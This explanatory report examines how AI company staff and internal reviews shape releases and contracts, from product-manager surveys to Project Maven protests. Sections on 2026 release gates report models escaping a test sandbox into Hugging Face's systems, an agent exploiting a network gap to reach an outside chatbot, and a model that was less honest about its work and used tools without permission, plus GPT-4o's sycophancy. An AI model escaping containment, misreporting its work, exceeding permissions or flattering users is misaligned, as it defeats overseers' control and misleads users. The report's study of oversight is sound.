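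Product managers did not think they had as much power as others thought they did. They said they upheld standards set higher up, and those in larger companies often assumed a specialized team was handling ethics. One said he trusted that colleagues had already approved a tool as responsible. If engineers leave the decision to the product manager, and the product manager leaves it to executives or another department, an objection can get lost without anyone rejecting it. More than three quarters of those surveyed said they or their team lacked a clear idea of what responsible use meant. Incentives were also a problem, because companies promoted people for shipping products.

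About 80 percent of respondents had nonetheless taken at least one step towards responsible use. The most common step was protecting private data, at 47 percent, and 38 percent had asked about a model's data or limitations. A product manager can do either without a budget or anyone's approval. Only 25 percent had audited an AI tool, and 14 percent had carried out adversarial testing, in which people try to make a system misbehave. Both take specialists and time and can delay a release.

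Smith and colleagues then estimated how each practice related to conditions at the respondent's workplace, controlling for industry and company size. Where leaders were committed to responsible AI, the odds of a given practice were between 1.9 and 4.4 times as high. Where the company had a policy on generative AI, the odds of adversarial testing were 14.4 times as high. Odds ratios exaggerate the change in probability. If 5 percent of people without a policy did such testing, a ratio of 14.4 would imply that about 43 percent of people with one did, which is less than nine times as many. The policy also may not have caused the testing, since a company that already wanted to test its systems might have written the policy to organize the work. Clear incentives had no statistically significant link with protecting data or documenting a system, which fits the idea that people can do these things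 on their own initiative.

Companies can also organize themselves so that objections reach someone with authority. Smith and colleagues cite research by Sloane and Zakrzewski on German start-ups, where ethical practices took hold when they became part of the group decision-making customary in German companies. An engineer there could raise a concern through this existing process without first finding an ally.

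### Why small fixes succeed and large objections fail

Small fixes succeed more often because fewer people have to agree to them. An engineer can usually correct a mistake in their own code or data, and a company normally wants its product to work as intended. Changing a feature takes other people's time and may displease a client. Canceling a product means giving up revenue, and the people who would have to approve the cancellation often have targets that depend on that revenue.

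Evidence may settle the matter when an engineer reports a bug, because managers want to know about bugs. It is much less useful against a payday loan business or a surveillance contract, because the managers know what the product does and want it to do that. The engineer then needs leverage, which comes from being hard to replace or from acting with others. One person Widder and colleagues interviewed thought management would listen if it stood to lose a large group of employees. Another had tried alone to organize a union.

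The size of a change only roughly predicts whether it will be accepted. The "maybe" answer for flood insurance needed little engineering, but it failed because the client saw no reason to have it. The move from facial identification to verification succeeded because it saved work, even though it altered an entire project.

Small successes may not amount to much influence, because other people would often have made the same correction. The crane company was already worried about its simulations and might well have found the data error without the engineer. When an engineer's values differ from the company's interests, an objection could make more difference but is less likely to succeed. Studies like Widder and colleagues' may still understate what staff achieve, because someone who quietly fixed a problem years ago may not remember it as an ethical concern. When engineers present a moral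 objection as a staffing or marketing problem, any record of the decision will probably include only the business reason.

### Should staff have this influence at all?

These engineers and researchers are unelected, and they differ from the people who use their products. In the UCL survey, 81 percent of respondents were men and 71 percent had doctorates. Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025) compared the views of 5,410 American adults and about 1,000 experts in 2024. The experts were far more positive about AI's potential, including its effect on jobs, and the men among them were more optimistic than the women. When Anthropic (2026) surveyed nearly 52,000 Americans, 64 percent feared that AI would cause job losses, the most common fear in every state. Only 7 percent of researchers in the UCL survey named jobs as their main worry, although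 they could choose only one worry and the public could choose several.

A critic could argue that staff influence merely moves power from one unelected group to another. An engineer who blocks a feature may deprive millions of people of something they want. When the customer is an elected government, a refusal may also frustrate a decision by voters' representatives. Executives are also unelected, but they answer to a board and can be sued or dismissed for what the company does. Researchers also don't seem especially keen to share their influence. The UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation found that they wanted the public involved "downstream, not upstream", which suggests consulting people about the uses of AI rather than about what researchers should develop.

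Defenders of staff influence can reply that the people who build a system know it best. O'Donovan and colleagues cite research in the sociology of technology which predicts that the people closest to a technology are less certain about it than those one step removed. If that holds for AI, a company that listens only to its managers will hear too little about what could go wrong. But staff have their own interests, and an engineer who owns a lot of company stock may be slow to notice a problem that would delay a release.

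Staff also do not need to represent the public if they are only one check among several. Reis argues that governments often have reason to rely on powerful companies rather than restrain them, because those companies add to national power. Laws alone are therefore unlikely to prevent every harm, and pressure from AI workers can help prevent some of the harms that laws miss. Reis accepts that these workers are relatively privileged, but thinks their privilege gives them influence they could put to good use.

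This reply is convincing when staff object openly, because a manager can overrule an engineer who speaks up in a meeting, and colleagues can point out mistakes in the argument. The reply doesn't justify secret resistance. One of Widder and colleagues' respondents deliberately did a poor job on a system for getting past spam filters, and another only pretended to have finished a task. Many people would sympathize with the first, but nobody else had the chance to judge whether either was right. Someone who did the same while training a widely used model could affect millions of people without their knowledge.

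The reply is also weaker for the few people who write a model's specification, because they set the rules rather than check someone else's decision. Publishing the specification and inviting criticism helps, since outsiders can then at least see what the writers chose.

Two thirds of the UCL respondents agreed that the people who create AI systems should be held responsible for what those systems do. If society is going to blame engineers for a system's effects, that is another reason they should be able to object before it is released.

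## Can internal review stop or change a release?

Large AI companies have set up formal reviews so that somebody hears objections before a release. An engineer who raises a risk in a team meeting depends on whoever runs the project to act on it, whereas a reviewer's job is to look for problems and record them. But these reviews differ widely between companies, and some give the people who find a problem little more power than an engineer has in a team meeting.

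### How a review body works

The product team may have to refer its own work for review under certain conditions, such as when the product could injure someone. In other organizations, any employee can refer a project, or a test score above a set level triggers a review automatically. A weakness of self-referral is that a team that wants to launch has reason to describe its product as harmless.

The reviewers may be full-time specialists, managers from several departments or people from outside the company. Specialists know the most about the risks, but they usually report to a manager who has to get along with the product teams. Outsiders are more independent but see only what the company shows them.

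Reviewers can hold a release until they are satisfied if their finding is binding, but if it is advisory, someone more senior reads it and decides. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, which covers severe harms such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, combines elements of both. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, recommends safeguards for a model. OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject the recommendation, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the decision.

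The framework also sets thresholds in advance. OpenAI commits not to deploy a model with "High" capability in a dangerous area until it has sufficiently reduced the risk. If a model reaches "Critical" capability, the company must also have safeguards during development, even if it doesn't plan to release the model. These thresholds limit how executives can respond to an inconvenient test result, as long as they accept the measurement and don't change the rule.

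### Google's caution before ChatGPT, and its haste afterwards

Google had a capable chatbot years before OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022. Two of its engineers, Daniel De Freitas and Noam Shazeer, worked on it, and Google presented it as Meena in 2020 and later developed it into LaMDA. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2023 that they had pressed Google to demonstrate the system publicly and give outside researchers access. Executives refused, saying it did not meet Google's standards for safety and fairness. Both engineers left in 2021 and founded Character.AI, which opened its own chatbot to the public in September 2022.

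The Google staff who wanted change in this case were pushing to release a chatbot, and they were able to do so by leaving the company. Google also had a commercial reason for caution. In December 2022 CNBC reported that Jeff Dean, then the head of Google's AI research, had told employees that giving people wrong information could damage Google's reputation, so it had to move more conservatively than a small startup. Reviewers' concerns about chatbots had matched the company's business interests until ChatGPT's success changed those interests within weeks.

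Google announced Bard, a chatbot based on LaMDA, in February 2023 and asked employees to try it. Bloomberg later reported that one employee had called it "a pathological liar" and that another had found its scuba diving advice likely to cause serious injury or death. A third had written "worse than useless: please do not launch" in a message group, where nearly 7,000 people saw the post.

In March 2023, according to the New York Times, two reviewers on Google's Responsible Innovation team recommended blocking the release of Bard, the company's chatbot. People familiar with the review told the newspaper that the team's director, Jen Gennai, removed this recommendation and played down the risks. Gennai disputed this account, saying that reviewers were not supposed to recommend whether to proceed, because Bard was an experiment, and that she had corrected inaccurate assumptions and added further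 risks. She told Bloomberg that she had passed the analysis to senior leaders from product, research and business, who approved a limited launch. Google opened Bard to users in the United States and Britain on March 21, with a waiting list and a warning that it could make mistakes.

The reviewers could not have stopped Bard on either account. Their director changed the finding before the decision-makers saw it, if the Times's sources are right, or the decision was never the reviewers' to make, if Gennai is right. The reviewers may have contributed to the limits and warnings, but Google had another reason to add those, because an error about the James Webb Space Telescope in Bard's first advertisement had helped cut its parent company's market value by about $100 billion in a day.

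### Microsoft's sensitive-uses review

Microsoft's review process has led to some documented refusals. Teams must refer a project to the company's Office of Responsible AI if it could affect someone's legal position or life opportunities, cause physical or psychological injury, or threaten human rights. The office sets requirements for the project and can pass hard cases to more senior people. In its 2024 transparency report, Microsoft counted more than 900 referrals since 2019, about 300 of them in 2023.

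In one early case, a California police department wanted real-time facial recognition in officers' body cameras and patrol cars. Microsoft has said that the review led it to conclude in 2018 that this use was premature. Its president, Brad Smith, said at Stanford University in 2019 that the software was trained mostly on pictures of white men, so officers would have held innocent women and members of minorities for questioning more often. Microsoft did agree to supply facial recognition to a prison, where it thought the risks were more limited.

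The review also restricted a product that Microsoft went on to sell. Custom Neural Voice makes a synthetic copy of a real person's voice, which a fraudster could misuse. Microsoft limited which customers could buy it, specified acceptable uses, and added technical checks to ensure that the speaker took part in making the copy.

Microsoft chose these examples itself, and the number of referrals is not a count of rejected projects. It also had outside reasons for caution about facial recognition. In February 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru published tests in which Microsoft's software got the gender of darker-skinned women wrong about a fifth of the time. Microsoft lost one sale by refusing, and the police department could still approach another supplier. Still, the reviewers seem to have had more effect than Google's did on Bard, probably because Microsoft had much less to lose by refusing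 one customer or attaching conditions to a product than Google had by holding back its answer to its main competitor.

A review also has no effect on work that never reaches it. Microsoft and OpenAI had a joint Deployment Safety Board to approve major releases of OpenAI's models. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told the New York Times in 2024 that Microsoft had tested a new version of its Bing search engine in India, using an early GPT-4, before the board approved it. Microsoft at first denied that the tests had used GPT-4, but later confirmed Kokotajlo's account and said the board had approved it afterwards.

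### How user ratings outweighed OpenAI's testers

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. Testers could report a problem with the update, but no rule set how much their doubts counted in the release decision. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update passed the company's review.

Before a launch, OpenAI ran automated tests of areas such as mathematics, coding and personality. Experienced staff also talked to the model in what the company informally called "vibe checks". Separate safety evaluations could block a launch, but they dealt mostly with harm by malicious users. Tests for deception and made-up facts mainly tracked progress and did not directly block a release. Finally, a small number of users tried the model in an A/B test, which compared their reactions to the new and old versions.

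The update included a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened the main signal that had limited sycophancy. The resulting model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. But the automated tests generally looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the model.

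Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. They did not identify sycophancy as the problem, and several were more concerned about a change in tone and style. OpenAI had researchers working on related subjects, such as emotional reliance on chatbots, but their work was not yet part of the launch process. Managers had to decide whether the testers' subjective impressions alone justified holding back the update, and they launched it.

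The rollout finished on Friday, April 25. By Sunday OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving, and that night it changed the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

The software developer Simon Willison (2025) thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was letting automated tests and A/B results overrule the vibe checks. That seems right, because the A/B test, like the new reward signal, relied on what users liked, and people often like flattery. The good result was therefore weak evidence about whether the training had gone wrong, and the testers had better evidence. In the company's defense, "slightly off" is a vague complaint, and testers probably feel that way about most new models, so a company that stopped every time would rarely release anything.

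The testers did not change the release, but after it failed, OpenAI promised to treat deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a launch. It also promised to act on qualitative evidence even when A/B results looked good. These promises gave testers' judgments a formal place in later release decisions.

### Advisers from outside the company

Google and Axon, which makes Tasers and police body cameras, appointed outside advisers instead. Google announced its Advanced Technology External Advisory Council on March 26, 2019. The eight members were to meet four times that year and advise on subjects such as facial recognition and fairness. One was Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. More than 2,000 Google employees petitioned for her removal because of her statements about transgender people and immigrants. One member resigned,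 and on April 4 Google dissolved the council, saying it could not function as intended in the current environment.

The employees had petitioned Google to remove one member of the council. Their petition almost certainly hastened the council's end, though outside criticism and the resignation also contributed. The petition is unlikely to have changed any product, since the council never met and could only have given advice.

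Axon's ethics board lasted longer and had some early influence. In 2019 it recommended against putting facial recognition in police body cameras, and Axon agreed. In May 2022 the board voted eight to four against even a limited police trial of a drone armed with a Taser. Later that month a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, then announced that the company would develop Taser drones to stop school shootings, a much broader plan than the one the board had rejected. Nine of the twelve board members resigned, and Axon paused the project within days of announcing it. Smith said the announcement was meant to start a public discussion and that he regretted that the members had left before the company could address their questions.

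The board's vote did not stop Smith, but the resignations embarrassed him in public at a time when many others were also criticizing the idea. Once off the board, the members who resigned could not use the same pressure again. The agreement on facial recognition held for about six years. In December 2025 police in Edmonton, Canada, began testing Axon body cameras that could recognize people on a watch list. Smith described the trial as early field research rather than a product launch.

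### The release gates of late 2026

By 2026, companies had to worry about models that could do harm before release. In July, OpenAI's models escaped their isolated environment during an internal cybersecurity test and broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI responded with stricter gates, which it described in November in "Managing frontier AI risk". The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 summarized them in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

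OpenAI has one gate before internal use and another before public release, and it assesses both the model and its safeguards at each. During research, OpenAI relies on isolation and monitoring because it does not yet trust a model's training to prevent harm. The first gate matters a great deal because employees use the model in their own work after it passes, and there it can reach the internet, the company's Slack messages and its source code. Before a public release, OpenAI runs further tests and brings in outside testers for its most capable models. The Safety Advisory Group may check the decision at any stage.

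OpenAI stopped work on its models several times in 2026, for different reasons. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 20, 2026) reported that the company had suspended internal access to a model built for long tasks after employees' use revealed failures that pre-deployment tests had missed. OpenAI wrote new tests and added monitoring before it restored limited access. In *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, Zvi Mowshowitz quoted an OpenAI employee who posts as "roon" and who saw this as a good sign because the company had withdrawn a well-loved system even though this hindered its own work. Mowshowitz was glad that OpenAI had done it but troubled that this counted as good news.

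In August OpenAI announced a two-week halt to reinforcement learning on its newest model intended for release, and held back its largest planned training run. The company suspected that its next model, Astra, would reach the "Critical" level for cyberattacks. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed this on September 1. Astra was the first model to get that rating, which requires stronger safeguards under the Preparedness Framework.

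The next pause began on September 20. An AI agent training on a search task had found a gap in the network settings and used it to send questions to an outside chatbot. 日本時事新聞 reports that the monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but it took two and a half hours to stop the job. OpenAI then suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1 while it investigated and added two independent barriers.

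During that pause, OpenAI also abandoned the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) reported that researchers had raised concerns in internal testing. The model was better than its predecessor at completing difficult tasks but less honest with users about what it had done. It would also continue without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). Beaumont described the decision as a delay, but *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model* (Ray, 2026) reported OpenAI's confirmation that it would not release the model.

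This is the clearest case here of staff findings stopping a frontier model. Unlike the GPT-4o testers, the researchers could name two faults and show that the new model was worse than the old one. OpenAI had also promised in 2025 to treat deception as a reason to block a launch. But the company was under other pressure too. It had already paused training, its chief executive was publicly calling for a slowdown, and AI executives were due to meet President Trump the next day. The findings gave OpenAI a specific reason to stop, but nobody outside the company can tell whether they would have been enough without that pressure. OpenAI gave up only this version and said it would work on the safety of more capable future models.

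### What staff can trigger

OpenAI's rules let employees below executive level trigger some actions. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* describes a monitoring system that alerts safety, security and research teams when a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary. OpenAI expects those teams to pause the activity concerned. Since the September incident, it has also described a central "Control Room" that can cut off a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order. Two stops are automatic, so nobody has to persuade a manager during an emergency. The job stops if the monitors detect that a model has reached the internet, and the output of frontier models in research stops if the Control Room itself fails.

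Employees have less power over a planned release. Any of them can nominate a safety incident for public disclosure, and the Safety Advisory Group resolves any disagreement. Disclosure helps outsiders learn what went wrong, but it does not delay a launch.

Anthropic's equivalent is its Responsible Scaling Policy. Under the May 2025 version, staff tested models for dangerous capabilities and wrote reports on them. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then decided whether the safeguards were good enough for release. Employees could report suspected breaches anonymously, which could prompt an investigation but did not block a release. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped its pledge to stop training more powerful models if it could not guarantee adequate safeguards in advance. It argued that stopping would achieve little if competitors carried on.

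Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework defines "critical capability levels", at which a model could cause severe harm without safeguards. Before the external launch of a model that has reached one, the company must review a safety case, a structured argument that the risk is acceptable. In September 2025 the company extended this requirement to large internal deployments of models that could greatly speed up AI research. Researchers can trigger this review by finding that a model has reached a critical level, but senior committees, such as the AGI Safety Council, judge the safety case.

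Outside evaluators could give staff another way to raise concerns. In September 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access", and in November the company named four organizations as its first embedded assessors. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found that they had less access than that. If an employee OpenAI has not pre-approved contacts Apollo Research, one of the four, Apollo must tell the company before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the organizations seemed to have permission to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's Slack. OpenAI replied that no standards for such programs exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen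 the relationships. For now, an employee who thinks managers are ignoring a risk cannot easily tell an assessor without the managers finding out.

### What separates a veto from advice

Whether internal review can stop a release depends largely on what happens when people disagree or are unsure. Bard was going to launch unless someone stopped it, so its reviewers had to prove that it was too dangerous. When a release requires approval, the team that wants it must show that the model is safe enough, and doubt delays the release. OpenAI has moved towards this approach for training as well. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* says that no frontier reinforcement learning run should continue without structured safety documentation, though it calls full safety cases an aspiration. A tester's feeling that a model is slightly off carries more weight under such a rule, because the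 team has to explain it before going ahead.

Reviewers are also better able to stop or change a release if the company has agreed in advance on what counts as failure. Executives facing a launch date and a competitor can excuse almost any result. A written threshold makes that harder, particularly if the company has published it. California fines large AI developers that break their own published safety frameworks, so ignoring a threshold in one now carries a legal risk.

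Reviewers' findings have to reach the decision-makers unedited. A company could let reviewers send their findings directly to a board committee and require anyone who overrules them to give written reasons. Executives could still go ahead with the release, but they would have to sign the decision. These rules may be the most useful protection for rank-and-file staff, who are unlikely to get a vote on the release.

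A veto is not permanent, because the executives it restrains can usually rewrite the policy behind it, as Anthropic's did. Technical staff probably have more influence earlier, when they decide what to test for. In April 2025 some OpenAI researchers were already studying how chatbots mirror their users. If they had turned that work into a launch test a few months sooner, managers would have had to discount a failing score as well as a few colleagues' unease to go ahead with the release.

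## Which protests changed products or contracts between 2018 and 2025?

Between 2018 and 2025, staff at Google, Amazon and Microsoft ran six well-known campaigns against projects that they thought would help governments kill, censor or spy on people. The companies dropped or restricted four of these projects. The evidence that staff caused the decision is strong only for Project Maven, Google's drone work for the Pentagon, which other companies then took over.

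### What Google built for Project Maven

The Pentagon started Project Maven in April 2017 because its drones recorded far more video than analysts could watch. Conger and Cameron revealed Google's part in it on March 6, 2018, in *Google Is Helping the Pentagon Build AI for Drones*. They reported that the Pentagon wanted software to detect up to 38 categories of objects, including vehicles, and to track people as they entered and left different places.

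Google said it was only providing open-source machine learning software that flagged images in unclassified footage for a person to review. Leaked documents suggest that it was more closely involved. According to The Intercept's *Leaked Emails Show Google Expected Lucrative Military Drone AI Work to Grow* (2018), an internal timeline described Google engineers continually improving the product with the military, including its user interface. In October 2017, a Google Cloud team visited Beale Air Force Base to meet the analysts who would start testing it the following June.

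How much the protest could achieve depended on which account of Google's work was right. The Pentagon could keep using free software without Google's involvement, but it would have found it harder to replace engineers who were adapting a system to its analysts' needs.

An army can use software that labels a truck in a video to decide what to strike, even though the software does not fire the missile. Kate Conger told PBS News Hour in June 2018 that some Google employees opposed any military work. Others feared that a computer, rather than a person, would someday decide whether to carry out a drone strike.

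### How staff found out

Google had kept the contract quiet. It worked through another contractor, ECS Federal, on terms that prevented press releases unless both sides agreed. One of the campaign's organizers, using the pseudonym Kim, told the writer Ben Tarnoff that employees began objecting around September 2017, when Google signed, and that at least a dozen teams knew about the project by January. People from Google's cloud, communications and AI research teams complained through official channels and to Diane Greene, the head of Google Cloud. The human resources and ethics compliance teams dismissed their concerns.

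The group then described the project on Google's internal social network, and word spread through the company in late February 2018. Colleagues reacted so strongly that the group helped write an open letter to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. According to Kim, the letter got about a hundred signatures on the first night and a thousand within a day.

At a company-wide meeting that day, a woman who said she had left the Defense Department to avoid such work asked what voice employees had besides the question session. Google co-founder Sergey Brin replied that being able to ask was the voice she had, and that few companies would allow it. Kim agreed that most companies wouldn't, but recalled that almost everyone found the answer out of touch. Another five or six hundred people signed that day.

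### The petition and the resignations

Shane and Wakabayashi (2018), in *Google Workers Urge C.E.O. to Pull Out of Pentagon A.I. Project*, reported that by April 4 more than 3,100 people, including dozens of senior engineers, had signed a letter asking Google to leave Project Maven and adopt a policy of never building "warfare technology". The count was nearly 4,000 by mid-May and, according to Tarnoff, eventually reached nearly 5,000. Google's parent company had about 85,000 employees at the time, so fewer than 6 percent signed.

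About a dozen Google employees had resigned or were resigning in protest by May, according to Gizmodo (2018), which called these the first known mass resignations over a Google business decision. Tarnoff later put the number in the dozens. Besides their concerns about drones, those leaving said executives had become less open about controversial decisions and less interested in objections. One said they could no longer recommend Google as a place to work.

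The campaign had no central leadership. One group of employees submitted questions about Maven for every company-wide meeting and got others to vote them up, another recorded the resignations, and another made jokes about the project on Google's internal meme site. In May, academics published a letter supporting the employees. Its signatories included Terry Winograd, who had supervised the doctoral work of Google co-founder Larry Page. Kim thought the letter had a massive effect because it gave the protesters the backing of recognized experts.

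Google's managers responded by holding more meetings, including three two-hour sessions, open to any employee, for the American, European and Asian offices. They argued that the ethics were complicated and that they could not stop the business while they worked on principles.

### What Google stood to gain

Greene told staff that the contract was worth "only" $9 million. But in September 2017, according to the leaked emails, Aileen Black of Google's defense sales team had put the whole deal at $25 million to $30 million, with $15 million going to Google over 18 months. She expected spending to grow to $250 million a year. She also called the project "directly related" to the Pentagon's plan to move to the cloud, apparently referring to JEDI, a cloud-computing contract worth up to $10 billion over ten years.

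Kim said that such discrepancies, once discovered, damaged managers as much as anything the campaign did. The emails also showed that executives had worried about publicity before any protest began. Fei-Fei Li, the chief AI scientist at Google Cloud, warned colleagues that a story about Google secretly building AI for weapons would be "red meat to the media".

On June 1, 2018, Greene told employees at a weekly meeting that Google would not seek another Maven contract when the current one expired in 2019. Slashdot's *Google Plans Not To Renew its Contract for Project Maven* quotes Conger's report, which cites three people's accounts of the meeting. They said Greene told employees that Google would not choose to pursue Maven today because the backlash had been terrible for the company.

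### Did the staff cause the decision?

Several other common reasons for a company to change its mind were absent here. The customer wanted to continue, no court or regulator had intervened, and Google expected the work to become more profitable. The press did put pressure on Google, but reporters relied on employees for much of what they knew, so this pressure was partly a result of the employees' own actions. Greene also reportedly gave the backlash as the reason.

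Google had little to lose by giving up Project Maven, which helped the protest succeed. The contract was worth $15 million, a very small sum for the company, and Google had only a slim chance of winning the Pentagon's much larger JEDI cloud contract. SiliconANGLE's *After employee backlash, Google nixes renewal of Project Maven military AI project* (2018) pointed out that the Pentagon planned to give all of JEDI to one supplier, and that most observers expected Amazon to win. A petition against advertising, Google's main source of revenue, would probably have failed.

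Some employees also withheld their labor. Bloomberg reported in June 2018 that a group of influential engineers in Google's cloud division had refused to build an "air gap", a security feature that physically separates one customer's data from everyone else's. Google needed it to compete for sensitive military work, and managers postponed it. Unlike signing a petition, refusing to build the feature directly kept Google from selling it, but only while managers accepted the delay. By 2024 Google was selling an air-gapped cloud approved for top-secret data.

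Google withdrew from the JEDI competition in October 2018. According to Scientific American's *Antiwar Movement Spreads among Tech Workers*, the company said that it lacked the required security clearances and could not be sure that the work would fit its new AI principles. The staff protest had led Google to issue those principles sooner and possibly in stronger terms, so it probably contributed to the withdrawal. However, the lack of clearances might have forced Google to drop out anyway.

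### What the AI Principles ruled out

Pichai published the principles on June 7, six days after Greene's announcement. Google promised not to design or deploy AI for weapons, or for other technologies whose main purpose was to cause or directly facilitate injury to people. It also ruled out surveillance that violated "internationally accepted norms", and anything whose purpose went against widely accepted principles of international law and human rights.

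Staff probably had more influence on what Google's AI principles said than on whether Google adopted any. Google was already working on "policies and safeguards" when the Maven story broke. Greene (2018), in *Incorporating Google’s AI Principles into Google Cloud*, said that Google had seen the need for principles when it first considered the contract, and that its leading AI researchers had helped guide them. Managers who had just agreed to analyze drone footage probably would not have announced a ban on weapons without a protest.

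The principles still gave staff less than they had asked for. The petitioners wanted no warfare technology at all, but Google said it would keep working with the military on cybersecurity, training, recruitment, healthcare, and search and rescue. It was also unclear whether the wording ruled out Maven itself. Someone could argue that the main purpose of labeling objects in a video is to save analysts' time, even if an officer later uses the labels to plan an attack.

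Google also refused to cancel the existing contract. Greene wrote that Google Cloud "honors its contracts", and the company kept working on Maven until March 2019.

### Who took over the work

As the Maven contract ended, Kent Walker, Google's senior vice president for global affairs, told staff in an email obtained by The Intercept (2019) that an unnamed technology company would take over the work and run some of it on Google's basic cloud computing service. Google's internal ethics review had approved this. Google's engineers were no longer training Maven's image recognition, but the project could still rent Google's computers.

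Forbes reported in 2021 that Amazon and Microsoft had won about $50 million of Maven work after Google quit. Palantir, a data analysis company, benefited most. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, says that Palantir stepped in shortly after Google left and has been the project's primary industry partner ever since. The ceiling on Palantir's Maven contract passed $1 billion in May 2025, so Black's forecast of rapid growth was plausible.

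Palantir's Maven Smart System does much more than the tool Google worked on. It combines drone and satellite video with other intelligence on one map. Computer vision models draw yellow boxes around possible targets, and the operator can compare the weapons within reach, order a strike and watch the result. According to CSIS, the United States used the system to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of its war with Iran in 2026. The Pentagon's chief AI officer said Maven helped the military strike 13,000 targets in 38 days (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). The number of users had doubled since January to more than 100,000.

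Google's employees therefore ended their company's participation but did not stop the project, though they may have delayed it. The Center for Public Integrity, a nonprofit newsroom, found the Pentagon "reeling" after Google's withdrawal. Belfield (2020), in *Activism by the AI Community*, judged that the activism of these years had paused the relationship between the American military and technology companies, and had perhaps complicated it permanently. Nobody has published an estimate of the length of any delay, which would require guessing how good Google's version would have been.

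The organizers had expected the objection that someone else would build the system if they refused. Kim answered that a refusal at one company encourages workers at others to refuse too. Microsoft's employees did oppose their company's JEDI bid that October, but Microsoft bid anyway and won the contract a year later. The Pentagon canceled it in 2021. The organizers' strategy could stop a project only if staff blocked it at every capable supplier, including companies such as Palantir that recruit people who want to do defense work.

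### How the weapons pledge ended

Google returned to military work gradually. In December 2022, Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle each won a share of JEDI's successor, a cloud contract worth up to $9 billion. On February 4, 2025, Google dropped the promises on weapons and surveillance from its principles, six years and eight months after making them.

In *Responsible AI*, the post announcing the change, Google said that AI had become as pervasive as mobile phones, that common standards now existed, and that countries were competing for leadership in an increasingly complex geopolitical landscape. It argued that democracies should lead and should work with businesses that share their values on AI that supports national security, among other aims. Google replaced the four bans with promises to stay consistent with widely accepted principles of international law and human rights, and to assess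 whether the benefits of its work substantially outweighed the risks. An engineer who objects to a weapons project can therefore no longer cite the bans to argue that it breaks the company's rules, and has to dispute the managers' judgment of its benefits and risks instead.

Fortune's *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025) noted that Google dropped the promise weeks after Pichai attended President Trump's inauguration. Changes inside Google also mattered. Laura Nolan, an engineer who had resigned over Maven, told Beatrice Nolan (2026), in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, that after the protest Google shut down many internal mailing lists and the social network where the campaign had begun, and that layoffs had made employees easier to replace. In 2026 the company agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on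 classified networks for "any lawful purpose", and it kept to that decision despite another staff letter.

The 2018 protest constrained Google for as long as managers feared another one. No outside body enforced the company's AI principles, and Google could replace them by publishing a blog post.

### Google's censored search engine for China

In August 2018, two months after the Maven decision, the journalist Ryan Gallagher revealed that Google was secretly building a search app code-named Dragonfly for China. To satisfy the Chinese government, the app would block websites and search terms, including those about human rights and peaceful protest. Google had stopped censoring its Chinese search results in 2010 and had largely left the market.

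About 1,400 employees signed a letter that month asking for more openness and a say in ethical reviews. In November, others publicly called on Google to cancel the project, and several hundred eventually signed the call under their own names. Jack Poulson, a research scientist, resigned. Belfield quotes two anonymous employees who were already tired of objecting to one project after another, which they called "unsustainable ethics whack-a-mole".

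Google's privacy staff seem to have done more immediate damage to Dragonfly than the letters did. The project's engineers had been using search data from a Google-owned Chinese website to work out which results they would have to block. Gallagher reported in December that members of the privacy team had confronted the managers responsible because nobody had told them about this. The engineers then lost access to the data, and Google moved several groups to other work. The privacy staff had the authority to review the use of personal data, so they could stop an essential part of the project without persuading anyone that censorship was wrong.

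Google told a Senate committee in July 2019 that it had ended Dragonfly, its censored search engine for China. Staff had made the secret project public and harder to build, but it might well have failed anyway. By then Vice President Mike Pence had publicly demanded that Google end it, members of both parties had criticized it, and human rights groups had campaigned against it. Google also still needed Beijing's permission to launch. It has not opened a censored search engine in China since. Chinese users already had Baidu and a censored version of Microsoft's Bing, so Google's decision denied them a product without reducing the censorship they faced.

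### Facial recognition for the police

A similar protest by Amazon employees failed in 2018. In May the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) published documents showing that Amazon was selling Rekognition, its facial recognition service, to police in Oregon and Florida. In June employees wrote to Amazon's chief executive, Jeff Bezos, and asked the company to stop selling the service to law enforcement and to stop hosting Palantir, which worked for the immigration authorities. One of them later wrote that more than 450 people had signed the letter. Managers defended the sales at a staff meeting in November, and Amazon met neither demand.

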